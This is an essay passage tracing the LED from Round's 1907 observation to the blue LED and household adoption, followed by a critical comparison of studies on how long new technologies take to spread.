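Henry Round reported light from a crystal diode in 1907, forty years before Bell Laboratories built a transistor. Yet LEDs made up only about 1% of the lamps in American buildings in 2010, before rising to nearly half by 2020. Most of the delay came from the lack of a bright blue LED, because white light requires blue. Engineers could make red LEDs from 1962, but nobody had a bright blue one until 1993.

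### The first glowing crystals

Round worked for the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Early radio receivers detected signals with a metal wire touching a crystal, sometimes of carborundum (silicon carbide). Round applied a voltage to a piece of carborundum and saw it glow yellow at low voltages and other colours at higher ones. He described this in a 24-line note in *Electrical World* and published nothing more about it.

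Oleg Losev, a Soviet radio laboratory technician with no academic qualifications, saw the same glow in the mid-1920s, apparently without knowing of Round's note. Zheludev, in *The life and times of the LED*, credits him with inventing the LED. Losev showed that the light did not come from heat, measured the current at which it began and varied its brightness up to 78,500 times a second. He also proposed the formula ν = eV/h, which physicists still use to calculate the light's frequency ν from the voltage V, the electron's charge e and Planck's constant h. His 1929 patent described using the light to transmit telephone and telegraph signals. He died of hunger in 1942 during the siege of Leningrad.

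Zheludev attributes the neglect of this work to Losev's isolation and the war. Losev never had a student or a co-author, and his noble birth held back his career under the Bolsheviks. But he published in British and German journals, so physicists elsewhere could have taken up the subject. A bigger obstacle was that nobody yet understood how semiconductors worked. Kurt Lehovec and colleagues at the US Army Signal Corps explained the glow only in 1951, using the theory of junctions that had led to the transistor. Silicon carbide was also a poor material for lighting, so more research on Losev's device would probably not have produced a useful lamp.

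### Red LEDs and their first markets

An LED's colour depends on the band gap of its material, which is the energy an electron gives up when it falls into a hole. If this energy leaves as light, the wavelength in nanometres is about 1,240 divided by the gap in electronvolts, so a wider gap gives bluer light.

Not every material releases the energy as light. A particle of light (a photon) carries almost no momentum, so an electron and a hole can combine and emit one straight away only if they have the same momentum, as they do in a "direct" material. In an "indirect" material, such as silicon or silicon carbide, they must also exchange momentum with a vibration of the crystal. That happens less often, and much of the energy turns into heat first.

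| Material | Band gap (electronvolts) | Type | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium arsenide | 1.4 | direct | infrared |
| Gallium arsenide phosphide | rises with phosphorus content | direct up to 45% phosphorus | infrared to red |
| Gallium phosphide | 2.2 | indirect | red to green, depending on doping |
| Gallium nitride | 3.4 | direct | ultraviolet |

James Biard and Gary Pittman of Texas Instruments noticed infrared light from a gallium arsenide diode in 1961. The next year, Nick Holonyak and a colleague at General Electric replaced some of the arsenic with phosphorus, which widened the band gap enough for the diode to emit red light. *Light Emitting Diodes* (1970), in Popular Electronics, reports that Texas Instruments was the first to sell LEDs, also in 1962, and that they were expensive.

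Three other laboratories, in Germany, Britain and the United States, worked on gallium phosphide. Their aims already included lighting and television, according to *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. Allen, one of the British researchers, recalled in *More on Early LEDs* (2003) that he and Jerzy Starkiewicz discovered in 1962 that good red light required both zinc and oxygen in the crystal. By 1968 several manufacturers were selling such LEDs.

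LEDs were far too dim to light a room, but they were bright enough for indicator lamps. IBM's System/360 computer of 1964 had high-voltage gas lamps on its control panel, which LEDs replaced in later models, according to the American university RPI. AT&T lit a telephone dial with two green LEDs. The first Pulsar watch with an LED display went on sale in 1972, and pocket calculators used similar displays. These displays drained batteries quickly, and by about 1980 liquid crystals had replaced them in most watches and calculators. LEDs remained in clock radios, compact disc players and other equipment that needed a small light.

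Brighter red LEDs later opened a market in brake lights and traffic signals, where producing only one colour was an advantage. An ordinary bulb in a red signal needs a filter that absorbs most of its light, whereas a red LED produces almost only red light. LEDs also saved cities the cost of sending crews to change bulbs, much as solar panels had saved coast guards trips to their buoys.

By 2004, LEDs lit car interiors, traffic signals and outdoor displays, but *Light-Emitting Diodes*, a book review in Physics Today that year, still described general lighting as something researchers expected. The review also reported that efficiency had doubled about every two years since the 1960s. That can't be right, because about twenty doublings over those four decades would be a millionfold improvement. The rate better fits the growth in light output per device, a trend that the engineer Roland Haitz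 turned into a forecast.

### Why blue was so hard

People see white when light of several colours reaches the eye together. Manufacturers can make white light by combining red, green and blue LEDs, or by coating a single LED with a phosphor, a material that absorbs photons and emits others with less energy. A phosphor can turn blue light into yellow or red, but not the reverse, because blue photons have more energy. Both methods therefore need a blue or ultraviolet LED.

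Emitting blue light of 450 nanometres requires a semiconductor with a band gap of about 2.8 electronvolts. Silicon carbide's band gap is wide enough, but its LEDs were extremely inefficient. Zinc selenide looked more promising, and in the early 1990s researchers used it to make a blue-green laser. But the material was difficult to dope, and the devices soon failed.

Gallium nitride had a wide, direct band gap, but two problems held it back for decades. Manufacturers normally grow a semiconductor on a slice of the same material, but nobody had large crystals of gallium nitride. Researchers had to grow it on sapphire, whose atoms have a different spacing, so the new crystal formed under strain and filled with defects. Gallium nitride was also naturally n-type. Adding magnesium should have created holes and made it p-type, but seemed to have no effect.

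Philips considered gallium nitride for lighting in the late 1950s. Its researchers could make only a powder of tiny crystals and could not form a junction in it, so they turned to gallium phosphide.

RCA, the American electronics company, came closer. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Physics recognizes research leading to high-brightness blue LEDs* (2014) describes how Herbert Maruska grew single-crystal films on sapphire at RCA in the late 1960s. His colleague Jacques Pankove added zinc and obtained green light. Maruska, whom RCA had sent to Stanford for graduate work, tried magnesium and obtained blue-violet light in 1972. But the magnesium layer was an insulator, not a p-type semiconductor, and the device was very inefficient. RCA then cancelled the project.

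Maruska said later that his original method could never have worked, because it also added oxygen, which may have disabled the magnesium. He had just set up a better method, now usually called MOCVD, when RCA stopped the work. In MOCVD, gases containing the required elements react on a hot surface and build up the crystal. By the mid-1970s most other groups had given up on gallium nitride too.

### Nagoya and Nichia

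Isamu Akasaki began working on gallium nitride at the Japanese company Matsushita in 1973 or 1974 and continued at Nagoya University from 1981, where Hiroshi Amano joined him. In 1986 they grew a good crystal by first depositing a 30-nanometre layer of aluminium nitride on the sapphire at about 500°C, then heating it to 1,000°C. The layer formed small crystals with a similar orientation, on which gallium nitride grew much more evenly than on bare sapphire. Defects were still common near the bottom but became rarer as the crystal thickened.

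An accidental observation led to a solution to the doping problem. In the late 1980s Amano and Akasaki noticed that gallium nitride containing zinc glowed more brightly after they had examined it in an electron microscope. They then tried the electron beam on crystals containing magnesium, which became p-type. In 1989 they made the first gallium nitride LED with a true p–n junction, which emitted ultraviolet light.

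Shuji Nakamura started working on gallium nitride in about 1988 at Nichia, a small Japanese chemical company specialising in phosphors. He built his own MOCVD reactor, with a second gas stream that pressed the first against the surface, and replaced the aluminium nitride layer with gallium nitride grown at low temperature. In 1992 he explained why the electron beam had worked. Ammonia supplied the nitrogen for the crystal but also released hydrogen, which bound to the magnesium and stopped it from creating holes. The beam had driven out the hydrogen, but only in small areas. Nakamura found that heating the whole crystal above 400°C in a gas without ammonia removed the hydrogen quickly, and manufacturers adopted this method.

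Pure gallium nitride emits light at 365 nanometres, which people can't see. Adding indium narrows the band gap and moves the light towards blue, but indium escapes from the surface at the usual growth temperature. Nakamura and a colleague therefore grew the indium-containing layer at about 800°C. They had to control the temperature closely because an error of one degree shifted the wavelength by about a nanometre. They then placed a thin layer of this material between two layers with wider band gaps. Electrons and holes collected in the thin layer, where they were more likely to meet and emit light.

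*Invention, development, and status of the blue light-emitting diode* (Feezell and Nakamura, 2018) gives the results of these changes. In the table, efficiency is the number of photons that leave the LED for every 100 electrons that pass through it.

| Device | Light output (milliwatts) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Early devices without a p-type layer | about 0.07 | not given |
| Nakamura's first with an indium layer, 1993 | 0.125 | 0.22% |
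| Improved version, published 1994 | 1.5 | 2.7% |
| Thinner indium layer, 1995 | 5 | 9.1% |

Nichia announced a commercial blue LED in late 1993, according to Compound Semiconductor's *LEDs Two decades of glorious growth*. Most specialists had been working on a different material. Speaking to Physics Today about a 1993 conference on zinc selenide, Steven DenBaars, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, recalled thousands of researchers working on that material and only three notable ones, Akasaki, Amano and Nakamura, working on gallium nitride.

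The blue LED would probably have come some years sooner if more laboratories had persisted. Maruska had an MOCVD reactor in the early 1970s, and the eventual fix for the doping problem needed little more than a furnace. Once Nakamura had everything he needed, efficiency rose fortyfold in about two years. But Akasaki had the right equipment and still needed more than a decade to grow a good crystal, and nobody working on gallium nitride suspected hydrogen until they found a clue with the electron microscope. It is also hard to see how anyone in 1975 could have known that gallium nitride was more promising than its rivals.

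### From blue light to a household bulb

In 1996 Nichia began selling a white LED made of a blue chip under a yellow phosphor. Some of the blue light passes through the phosphor, which turns the rest yellow, and the eye sees the mixture as white. Nichia already made phosphors, which presumably helped. The early white LEDs were dim and expensive, and their light looked cold and bluish.

The overall efficiency of an LED chip is the share of electrons that reach the light-emitting layer, multiplied by the share of those that produce a photon there and the share of photons that escape from the chip. Escape was a severe problem because gallium nitride bends light so strongly that a photon can leave through a flat surface only if it arrives within about 24 degrees of the perpendicular. Photons set out in all directions, and only (1 − cos 24°)/2, or about 4%, fall within that cone. The surface reflects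 the rest, and the chip eventually absorbs most of them. From 2000 to 2015 engineers concentrated on letting more light out, for instance by roughening the surface or by patterning or removing the sapphire substrate.

Sales of LEDs for screens paid for much of this development. A liquid crystal display produces no light, so it needs a lamp behind or beside it. In a phone, that lamp has to be thin and run on a small battery, but it needs to produce only a little light, so the price per lumen (the unit of visible light) hardly mattered. Phone makers adopted white LEDs when colour screens spread in the early 2000s. Laptops and televisions followed, and around 2010 television makers bought so many LEDs that manufacturers built large new factories. Chinese local governments subsidised some of these, and the resulting surplus of chips pushed down prices just as household LED bulbs were reaching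 the shops.

LED bulbs that fit household sockets had existed for years, but they were dim. The first as bright as a 60-watt incandescent bulb went on sale in about 2010. In 2012 Philips launched a bulb that had won a $10 million prize from the US government. It used 10 watts, produced 940 lumens and cost $60, or $64 per thousand lumens. In 2013 the American manufacturer Cree introduced an 800-lumen bulb for about $13, or $16 per thousand lumens. Basic LED bulbs now often cost $2 or less in multipacks. An incandescent bulb of similar brightness cost about 50 cents.

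At these prices, whether an LED was worth buying depended on how much electricity it saved. *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization* (Lee, Donnelly and Phillips, 2024), a study for the US Department of Energy, estimates that the average American home lamp is on for 1.6 hours a day. At that rate, a 60-watt bulb would use 35 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $4.20 in 2012, while a 10-watt LED would use 70 cents' worth. With those savings, the $60 bulb would take 17 years to pay for itself, the $13 bulb less than four years, and a $2 bulb about seven months.

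Estimates of how much light LEDs produce per watt vary widely, partly because laboratory records are far ahead of ordinary bulbs. Physics Today reported a record of over 300 lumens per watt in 2014, compared with 16 for incandescent bulbs and 70 for fluorescent tubes. IEA's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026) puts the best products on sale today at up to 230 and the average at close to 100, roughly double the 2015 average. The 2015 average must therefore have been about 50, which is no better than the report's figure for a compact fluorescent lamp (a small folded fluorescent tube that fits a household socket).

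### Compact fluorescents, bans and subsidies

Compact fluorescents were the LED's most difficult competitor because they already offered most of the energy saving. In a book published before LED bulbs were common, the IEA reported that a good compact fluorescent needed only a quarter of the power of an incandescent bulb, but that most people still bought incandescents. Many disliked the colour of the light or the wait for full brightness, and each lamp contained a little mercury.

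A home that already had compact fluorescents gained little from LEDs. Replacing a 14-watt fluorescent with a 10-watt LED saves less than 30 cents a year if the light is on 1.6 hours a day. At that rate, the fluorescent lasts nearly 14 years (about 8,000 hours), while an incandescent bulb lasts less than two (about 1,000 hours). The IEA considers this one reason Europe and North America, which had many compact fluorescents and improved halogen bulbs, switched more slowly than China and India.

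Governments also restricted the old bulbs. Argentina, Brazil, Bolivia and Chile were among the first to end sales or imports of incandescent bulbs. The European Union withdrew most incandescent bulbs from sale between 2009 and 2012 and most halogen ones in 2018. An American law of 2007 set efficiency standards, phased in between 2012 and 2014, that ordinary incandescent bulbs could not meet. About 110 countries now have minimum standards for lighting, according to the IEA.

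Such rules did not at first require anyone to buy an LED. Halogen bulbs, which are incandescent bulbs with a hotter filament, met the American standard of 2012 to 2014. The government began enforcing a stricter standard of 45 lumens per watt only in 2023, when nearly half of the lamps in American homes were already LEDs. Policy did help, because the earlier standard removed the cheapest alternative to LEDs and electricity companies offered rebates on them. But the timing suggests that falling prices mattered more in the United States.

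Public purchasing had a clearer effect in India. A government programme called UJALA bought LED bulbs in bulk and sold them cheaply to households. The price it paid manufacturers fell from about 310 rupees a bulb in 2014 to about 40 in 2016. World prices were also falling, but much more slowly.

### How quickly homes switched

American data come from two kinds of study. Lee and colleagues estimated the number of lamps in place from building audits and sales records. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nearly half of U.S. households use LED bulbs for all or most* (2022) and *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026) report what households said in surveys.

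| Measure (United States) | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED share of lamps in all buildings | 1% | 8% | 48% | |
| LED share of lamps in homes | | 7% | 48% | |
| Homes lit mostly or entirely by LEDs | | 4% | 47% | 63% |
| Homes lit mostly or entirely by compact fluorescents | | 32% | 12% | 7% |
| Homes lit mostly or entirely by incandescents or halogens | | 31% | | 10% |

Growth slowed sharply after 2020. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the household figures for 2015 and 2020, would have predicted that 91% of homes would use mostly LEDs by 2024. The actual figure was 63%. People tend to replace a bulb only when it fails, and the remaining older bulbs are probably often in places where people seldom use them. An incandescent bulb used for ten minutes a day in a cupboard can last 16 years. The 63% also doesn't include homes with an even mixture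 of bulbs. By 2024, 90% of homes had at least some LEDs, but just 37% used only LEDs indoors.

Worldwide figures are less consistent. The BBC's *Why LEDs haven't yet cut energy use for lighting*, which includes a photograph from late 2023, reports that LEDs made up half of lighting sales. *The Global Lighting Market*, by the market research firm CSIL, puts the share at about 65% in 2018 and over 80% more recently. CSIL refers to luminaires (complete light fittings), which may explain some of the gap, since builders and businesses often install LED fittings where a household would change a bulb. The IEA's figures for 2026 put LEDs' market share above 85% in China and 75% in India, and between 50% and 85% across much of Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America.

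The IEA estimates that about 30% of the lamps in the world's homes are not yet LEDs. In 2016, Optics & Photonics News suggested that nine out of ten light bulbs could be LEDs within ten years. That was too optimistic for bulbs in use, though the LED share of sales in some countries has come close to 90%.

Electricity savings also depend on how much light people use. Lee and colleagues estimate that American homes used 175 terawatt-hours for lighting in 2010 and 76 in 2020. Worldwide, however, buildings have used roughly the same amount of electricity for lighting over the past decade. The IEA estimates that indoor lighting would use about 70% more electricity without that decade's efficiency gains. Floor area grew by over 20%, which offset part of these gains, and more lamps and heavier use probably offset the rest.

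### Three lags

The most useful endpoint for comparing the lags is 2020, when LEDs made up 48% of the lamps in American homes and 47% of households used mostly LEDs.

| Starting point | Year | Years until 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First visible red LED | 1962 | 58 |
| First bright blue LED | 1993 | 27 |
| First LED bulb as bright as a 60-watt incandescent on sale | about 2010 | about 10 |

For household lighting, the blue LED is a better starting point than the red one. There is a case for calling the red LED the invention, because it produced light in the same way as a modern LED bulb, but making it cheaper or more efficient could not have turned it into a white lamp. The 58-year figure mostly shows how long a useful but incomplete invention can exist before someone supplies the missing part.

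Of those 58 years, 31 passed before there was a bright blue LED, and for about half of that time very few people were trying to make one from gallium nitride. Engineers and manufacturers then took 17 years to produce a bulb that could replace an ordinary one. Households switched half their lamps in only about ten more years, partly because the new bulbs fitted the old sockets and most incandescent bulbs burned out within a couple of years.

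## How long do new technologies usually take, and is the delay shrinking?

The lags in the four histories range from 5 years, for the first transistor hearing aid, to 69 years, for solar cells to supply 5% of the world's electricity. Studies of larger samples give averages between 22 and 47 years, largely because researchers start and stop counting at different events. New technologies now reach most countries sooner than they used to, but the evidence that the delay is shrinking is weaker than it first appears. The most dramatic evidence comes from mobile phone networks, and a sample of recent inventions can include only those that have already spread.

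### Thirteen technologies under one rule

Gross and colleagues applied their rule, which counts from invention to 20% of peak use, to 13 technologies. (For power stations, they used installed capacity.)

| Technology | Where | Invention | Market introduction | Widespread use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | World | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine | Britain | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
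| LED lighting | Britain | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | 24 so far |
| Video recorder | Britain | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery (consumer) | World | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone | United States | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp | Britain | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
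| Cathode-ray television | United States | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined gas and steam turbines | Britain | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power (grid-connected) | Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car | United States | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median time from invention to widespread use was 32 years. The median time from invention to market was 18 years, as was the median time from market to widespread use. (The medians of two stages need not add up to the median of the whole.) Which stage took longer varied by technology. The video recorder took 19 years to reach the market and only 8 more to become widespread, while the compact fluorescent lamp took 5 years to reach the market and 27 more to become widespread.

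The four electricity-generating technologies took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Gross and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because power stations last for decades, so utilities replace them slowly, but they warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. The 46 years for gas and steam turbines include 15 years of European restrictions on burning gas, and removing those years from that one case would lower the median for power generation to 39.5.

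The overall median of 32 years also counts the LED's lag as 24 years, from 1992 to 2016, even though LEDs were only 0.6% of the lamps in British homes in 2016. Leaving LEDs out raises the median to 35.5 years, but that probably overcorrects. In American buildings, LEDs went from 8% of lamps in 2015 to 48% in 2020. If Britain followed a similar path, LEDs passed 20% there by 2020, a lag of at most 28 years, and the median stays at 32.

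Invention is defined less consistently than widespread use. The count for LCD television starts with a 14-inch colour set that Sharp developed in 1988, which was already close to the product later sold. The count for the cash machine starts with a British project to dispense oil to tanker drivers who presented a punched card, and the count for the mobile phone starts when a concept was presented at Bell Laboratories. Cathode-ray television dates from 1912, when the Russian physicist Boris Rosing used such a tube as a display, 26 years before all-electronic sets went on sale in the United States. LCD television seems to have spread more than twice as fast as cathode-ray television, but its count also starts at a later stage of development.

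### How a growing market lengthens the lag

If a technology is still spreading, the 20% rule gives a longer lag each time someone updates the data. The 2009 date for German solar power is based on the 39.3 gigawatts installed by 2015. By early 2025 Germany had over 100 gigawatts, and a fifth of that is at least 20 gigawatts, a level the country reached in 2011. The lag has therefore grown from 55 years to 57. The change is small because German capacity was growing fast around 2010.

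World capacity gives a larger change.

| Peak used | World capacity (gigawatts) | 20% threshold (gigawatts) | Year passed | Years since 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | about 230 | 46 | 2011 | 57 |
| End of 2025 | about 2,970 | about 595 | about 2019 | about 65 |
| If growth stops at 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2024 | 70 |

The third row is only an illustration, but at the current rate of about 600 gigawatts a year, the world would reach that level in the late 2030s. Solar power's early history is the same in every row, so the lag grows only because the market turned out to be bigger.

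If the amount in use grows by a constant fraction g every year, it was at 20% of its latest level ln 5 / ln(1 + g) years before the latest data. For growth of 30% a year, that is about six years. Anyone who applies the rule during such growth will find that the technology became widespread about six years before their latest data, whether they do the study in 2015 or 2025. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* that researchers can measure the time from first adoption to saturation only after diffusion is complete.

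The 20% rule would give an absurdly late date for the transistor's widespread adoption, in the 2020s. Nearly all transistors are now inside chips, and if the number in use doubles every two years, it passed a fifth of its current level less than five years ago.

Gross and colleagues' date of 2006 for lithium-ion batteries holds only because they counted consumer batteries alone. The consumer batteries in use that year could hold at most 24 gigawatt-hours. More than 17 million electric cars were sold in 2024, and at 40 kilowatt-hours each, their batteries would hold 680 gigawatt-hours. A fifth of that is 136 gigawatt-hours, far more than the 2006 total.

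The rule can give a strangely late date even for a technology that has come and gone, whose peak is known. Americans owned over 215 million cathode-ray televisions at the peak in the mid-1990s. The number first reached a fifth of that in 1956, when most American households already had a television. Later growth came largely from a rising population and from families buying a second or third set.

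### What the other averages measure

Bento and Wilson measured only the formative phase, which leaves out the laboratory years and most of diffusion. For 16 energy technologies, this phase lasted 22 years on average by their preferred markers. The shortest was 4 years, for a method of refining oil called fluid catalytic cracking, and the longest was 85, for the stationary steam engine. Without the steam engine, the average would be 18 years.

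The choice of starting point matters most for wind turbines and electric bicycles, which were both first used almost a century before continuous production began. With the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology, the average delay rises from 22 years to 75.

Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied the sales "takeoff" of 30 consumer and industrial products introduced in the United States over about 150 years. Takeoff is the point when slow early sales give way to rapid growth. According to Bento and Wilson, the products took an average of 30 years to get from invention to market and another 14 to take off.

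Agarwal and Bayus argue that the first versions of a product are primitive and that sales grow once new firms enter the market and improve the product. They dispute the usual view that falling prices are the main cause of a takeoff. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) likewise describe a few firms competing at first, then a surge of new ones before the market grows. The date of a takeoff therefore depends on how many companies enter the market, as well as on the product.

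Their mean of 44 years to takeoff is longer than the median of 32 years to widespread use that Gross and colleagues found, even though takeoff normally comes before widespread use. Part of the gap arises because a few very slow cases pull a mean upwards. (The mean of the 13 lags in the first table is 36.5 years.) The rest presumably comes from differences in the products studied and in how inventions were dated. Individual products can also be far from any average. The household trash compactor, for example, went on sale in 1971, a year after its inventors patented it.

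The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long after its invention a technology reaches a particular country. Their 2008 average was 47 years, for 15 technologies in 166 countries, as McCune (2008) reported in *Technology Adoption*. The version they published in 2010 gave 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks, and found an average of 41 years.

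These lags are estimates, because for many countries nobody recorded the first use. In simplified form, the model is

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag before the technology reached the country. The constant a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology, and b is steady long-term growth. The last term rises steeply just after arrival and then flattens out. In the nth year after arrival, it adds roughly c/n to the growth rate. With c equal to 1, that is 20% a year after five years but only 5% after twenty. If use in a country is still growing very fast, the technology probably arrived recently, and the model can estimate when, even if the statistics start years later.

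The method doesn't always work. Fink and colleagues had data for 2,233 combinations of country and technology and discarded 43% of the results as implausible or imprecise. Their test of plausibility was also lenient, since it allowed lags that put a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention. At least a tenth of the lags they kept for 4G mobile networks are negative.

Several technologies appear in more than one study, which makes the differences easier to see.

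| Technology | Bento and Wilson: first series production to 2.5% of potential adopters | Gross and colleagues: invention to 20% of peak use | Fink and colleagues: invention to arrival in the average country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 23 | 69 | 39 |
| Wind power | 15 | 40 | 23 |
| Mobile phone | 14 | 29 | 14 |
| Nuclear power | 13 | 39 | |
| Compact fluorescent lamp | 20 | 32 | |
| Solar power | | 55 | 56 |

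Even studies that both start from "invention" may mean different events. Gross and colleagues date wind power from a 200-kilowatt Danish turbine of 1957, and Fink and colleagues from a much larger one of 1978. Their figures for solar power, 55 and 56 years, are close only by coincidence. The 55-year period ends when German capacity reached a fifth of its 2015 level, and the 56-year period ends when solar power arrived in the average country of a sample of 35.

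Pooling these numbers into one "typical delay" would therefore make no sense. Someone estimating when a new laboratory device might be in common use can refer to the 32-year median. The 22-year average applies only once a product is in continuous production. The 41-year average covers many poor countries, where a technology may arrive long after it has become common elsewhere.

Estimates of the delay are also longer for changes broader than a single technology. Gross and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Carlota Perez that "technological revolutions", such as steam railways or electricity, took 43 to 66 years to mature. They also cite an estimate of 80 to 130 years for clusters of related energy technologies to become dominant worldwide.

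### Evidence that adoption is speeding up

Some of the best evidence comes from American homes, where the marketing scholar Christophe Van den Bulte studied 31 electrical household products introduced between 1923 and 1996. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the first chapter of a 2026 report by the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), summarises his findings. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s this took about half as long.

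Van den Bulte linked the change partly to higher incomes, low unemployment and changes in households, so a new appliance might not spread as quickly when incomes are stagnant. Some later products could also use existing broadcasting networks. The study covers only the years after a product had begun to spread, so it can't show whether inventions leave the laboratory any sooner.

The international data show an even larger change. Fink and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the lag against the year of invention, and found that the lag fell by 1.1% for each later year. At that rate, a technology invented a century after another would reach the average country in about a third of the time. The lags in their table, weighted by the number of countries, average about 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 17 years for later ones.

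The 17-year figure combines two groups with very different delays. Solar power, wind power and electric cars took 39 years on average, while the other technologies invented since 1950 took 11. The table compares the three energy technologies' delays with the fitted line's predictions.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Lag predicted by the line | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 18 | 56 |
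| Electric car | 1973 | 14 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 13 | 23 |

The electric car's lag is counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but electric cars were already common on American streets in 1900. Counting from those earlier cars would be more natural and would make the lag far longer. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach even 1% of their market. Nuclear power reached that share within 20 years in France, while solar power took more than 50 years and direct reduced iron, which is made without a blast furnace, took 60.

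Mobile networks are at the other extreme. Fink and colleagues report that the lag shrank by 0.9% a year for technologies invented before 1990 and by 5.7% a year for those invented later. But the later group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, which are three generations of the same technology, and each could use existing operators, sites and customers.

These networks also have a more favourable starting date. Fink and colleagues count 2G from its launch in Finland in 1991, 3G from its launch in Japan in 2001 and 4G from its launch in Norway in 2009, which leaves out all the years of development. They count solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Laboratories. If they had started from 1991, the year that Gross and colleagues give for the market introduction of grid-connected solar power, the average lag would be 19 years instead of 56. (Comparisons of AI with earlier technologies, such as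 the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also tend to start from a product launch, in AI's case that of ChatGPT.)

Menéndez, Fink and Raffo (2026) go further in *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, writing that economies are adopting new technologies more than 60 times faster than ever before. That figure is close to the ratio between the longest and shortest average lags in their earlier paper, which were 119 years for steam and motor ships and 2 years for 4G. If the figure comes from that ratio, it compares the arrival of a new kind of ship, counted from 1788, with an upgrade to existing phone networks.

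There is much less evidence that the years before market introduction are shrinking. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. They also cite research on consumer durables that found no shortening of the time between invention and launch. Some studies of what happens after launch found faster takeoffs after the Second World War, while others found no acceleration.

Judging by WIPO's figures, knowledge seems to be travelling faster, but products still take a long time to develop. The time before a patent gets its first citation from another country has halved in 50 years. But a scientific article still takes an average of 10 years to get its first citation in a patent, and a genetically modified crop takes about 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Once approved, such a crop can spread quickly. Genetically modified cotton covered 80% of American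 cotton land within about ten years and the same share of South Africa's in five.

### Arrival and use

A country can adopt a technology early and still use very little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer examined two centuries of data and found that the adoption lag between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how much they eventually used each technology had widened. In their model, these two changes account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between these countries since 1820.

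The newer data show the same pattern for most technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, after allowing for the size of their economies. For cars, the figure is 24%. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for the more recent ones.

For mobile networks, the gap between poorer countries and advanced economies seems to have closed. Estimates put poorer countries at 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, which WIPO treats as an encouraging sign that they are catching up. However, these figures measure how many people live within range of a signal, not how many use it. Coverage can't exceed 100% of the population, so once rich countries are close to that limit, the gap is bound to narrow as others build networks.

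The same paper's estimates for ownership and use are much lower, at 43% for mobile phones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers. These come from an older dataset, so part of the gap may have closed since. Wind power is better evidence of catching up. Measured by electricity generated, developing economies are at 99% of the advanced level, although this estimate covers only 32 countries.

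### The missing slow cases

Recent inventions would seem to spread faster than older ones even if adoption times had not changed. Suppose that in every period, inventors produce six technologies that will take 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years to become widespread, and that a researcher in 2020 lists only those that are already widespread.

| Year of invention | Lags the researcher can observe by 2020 | Average |
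|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 35 |
| 1980 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 |
| 2000 | 10, 20 | 15 |

Inventions spread no faster in 2000 than in 1960, but the average falls from 35 years to 15 because the slower inventions of 1980 and 2000 are not on the list yet.

This selection bias affects the table of 13 technologies. The seven invented before 1960 have a median lag of 44 years, and the six invented later have a median of about 26 years. But the data end in about 2016, so a technology invented in 1988 could have a completed lag in the table only if it took 28 years or less. The older group also includes all four power technologies. Gross and colleagues noticed that newer products seemed faster but said confirming this would take a larger sample spread more evenly over time.

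Solar power shows how the bias works. It was missing from the earlier international dataset, and Fink and colleagues added it only after it had spread to dozens of countries. A list of widespread technologies made in 1990 would have included the transistor but not solar power, the lithium-ion battery or LED lighting. All three already existed in some form, but the list would have left out their long lags.

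One way to reduce the bias is to include inventions that are not yet widespread and record each one's delay as "at least" the number of years so far. Another is to take every invention from two periods and compare how many became widespread within, say, 20 years. Both methods need a list of inventions drawn up before anyone knows which will succeed, and none of these studies has one.

These studies also leave out failures. Gross and colleagues chose technologies that had succeeded in at least some markets, a choice they call "largely pragmatic" because those technologies had good data. Bento and Wilson's 16 technologies had all reached a mass market, and the international dataset covers major technologies in wide use in both rich and poor countries. The 32-year median therefore describes only inventions that eventually succeeded, and cannot be used to calculate the chance that a new invention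 will be widespread in 32 years.

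## What makes the delay long or short?

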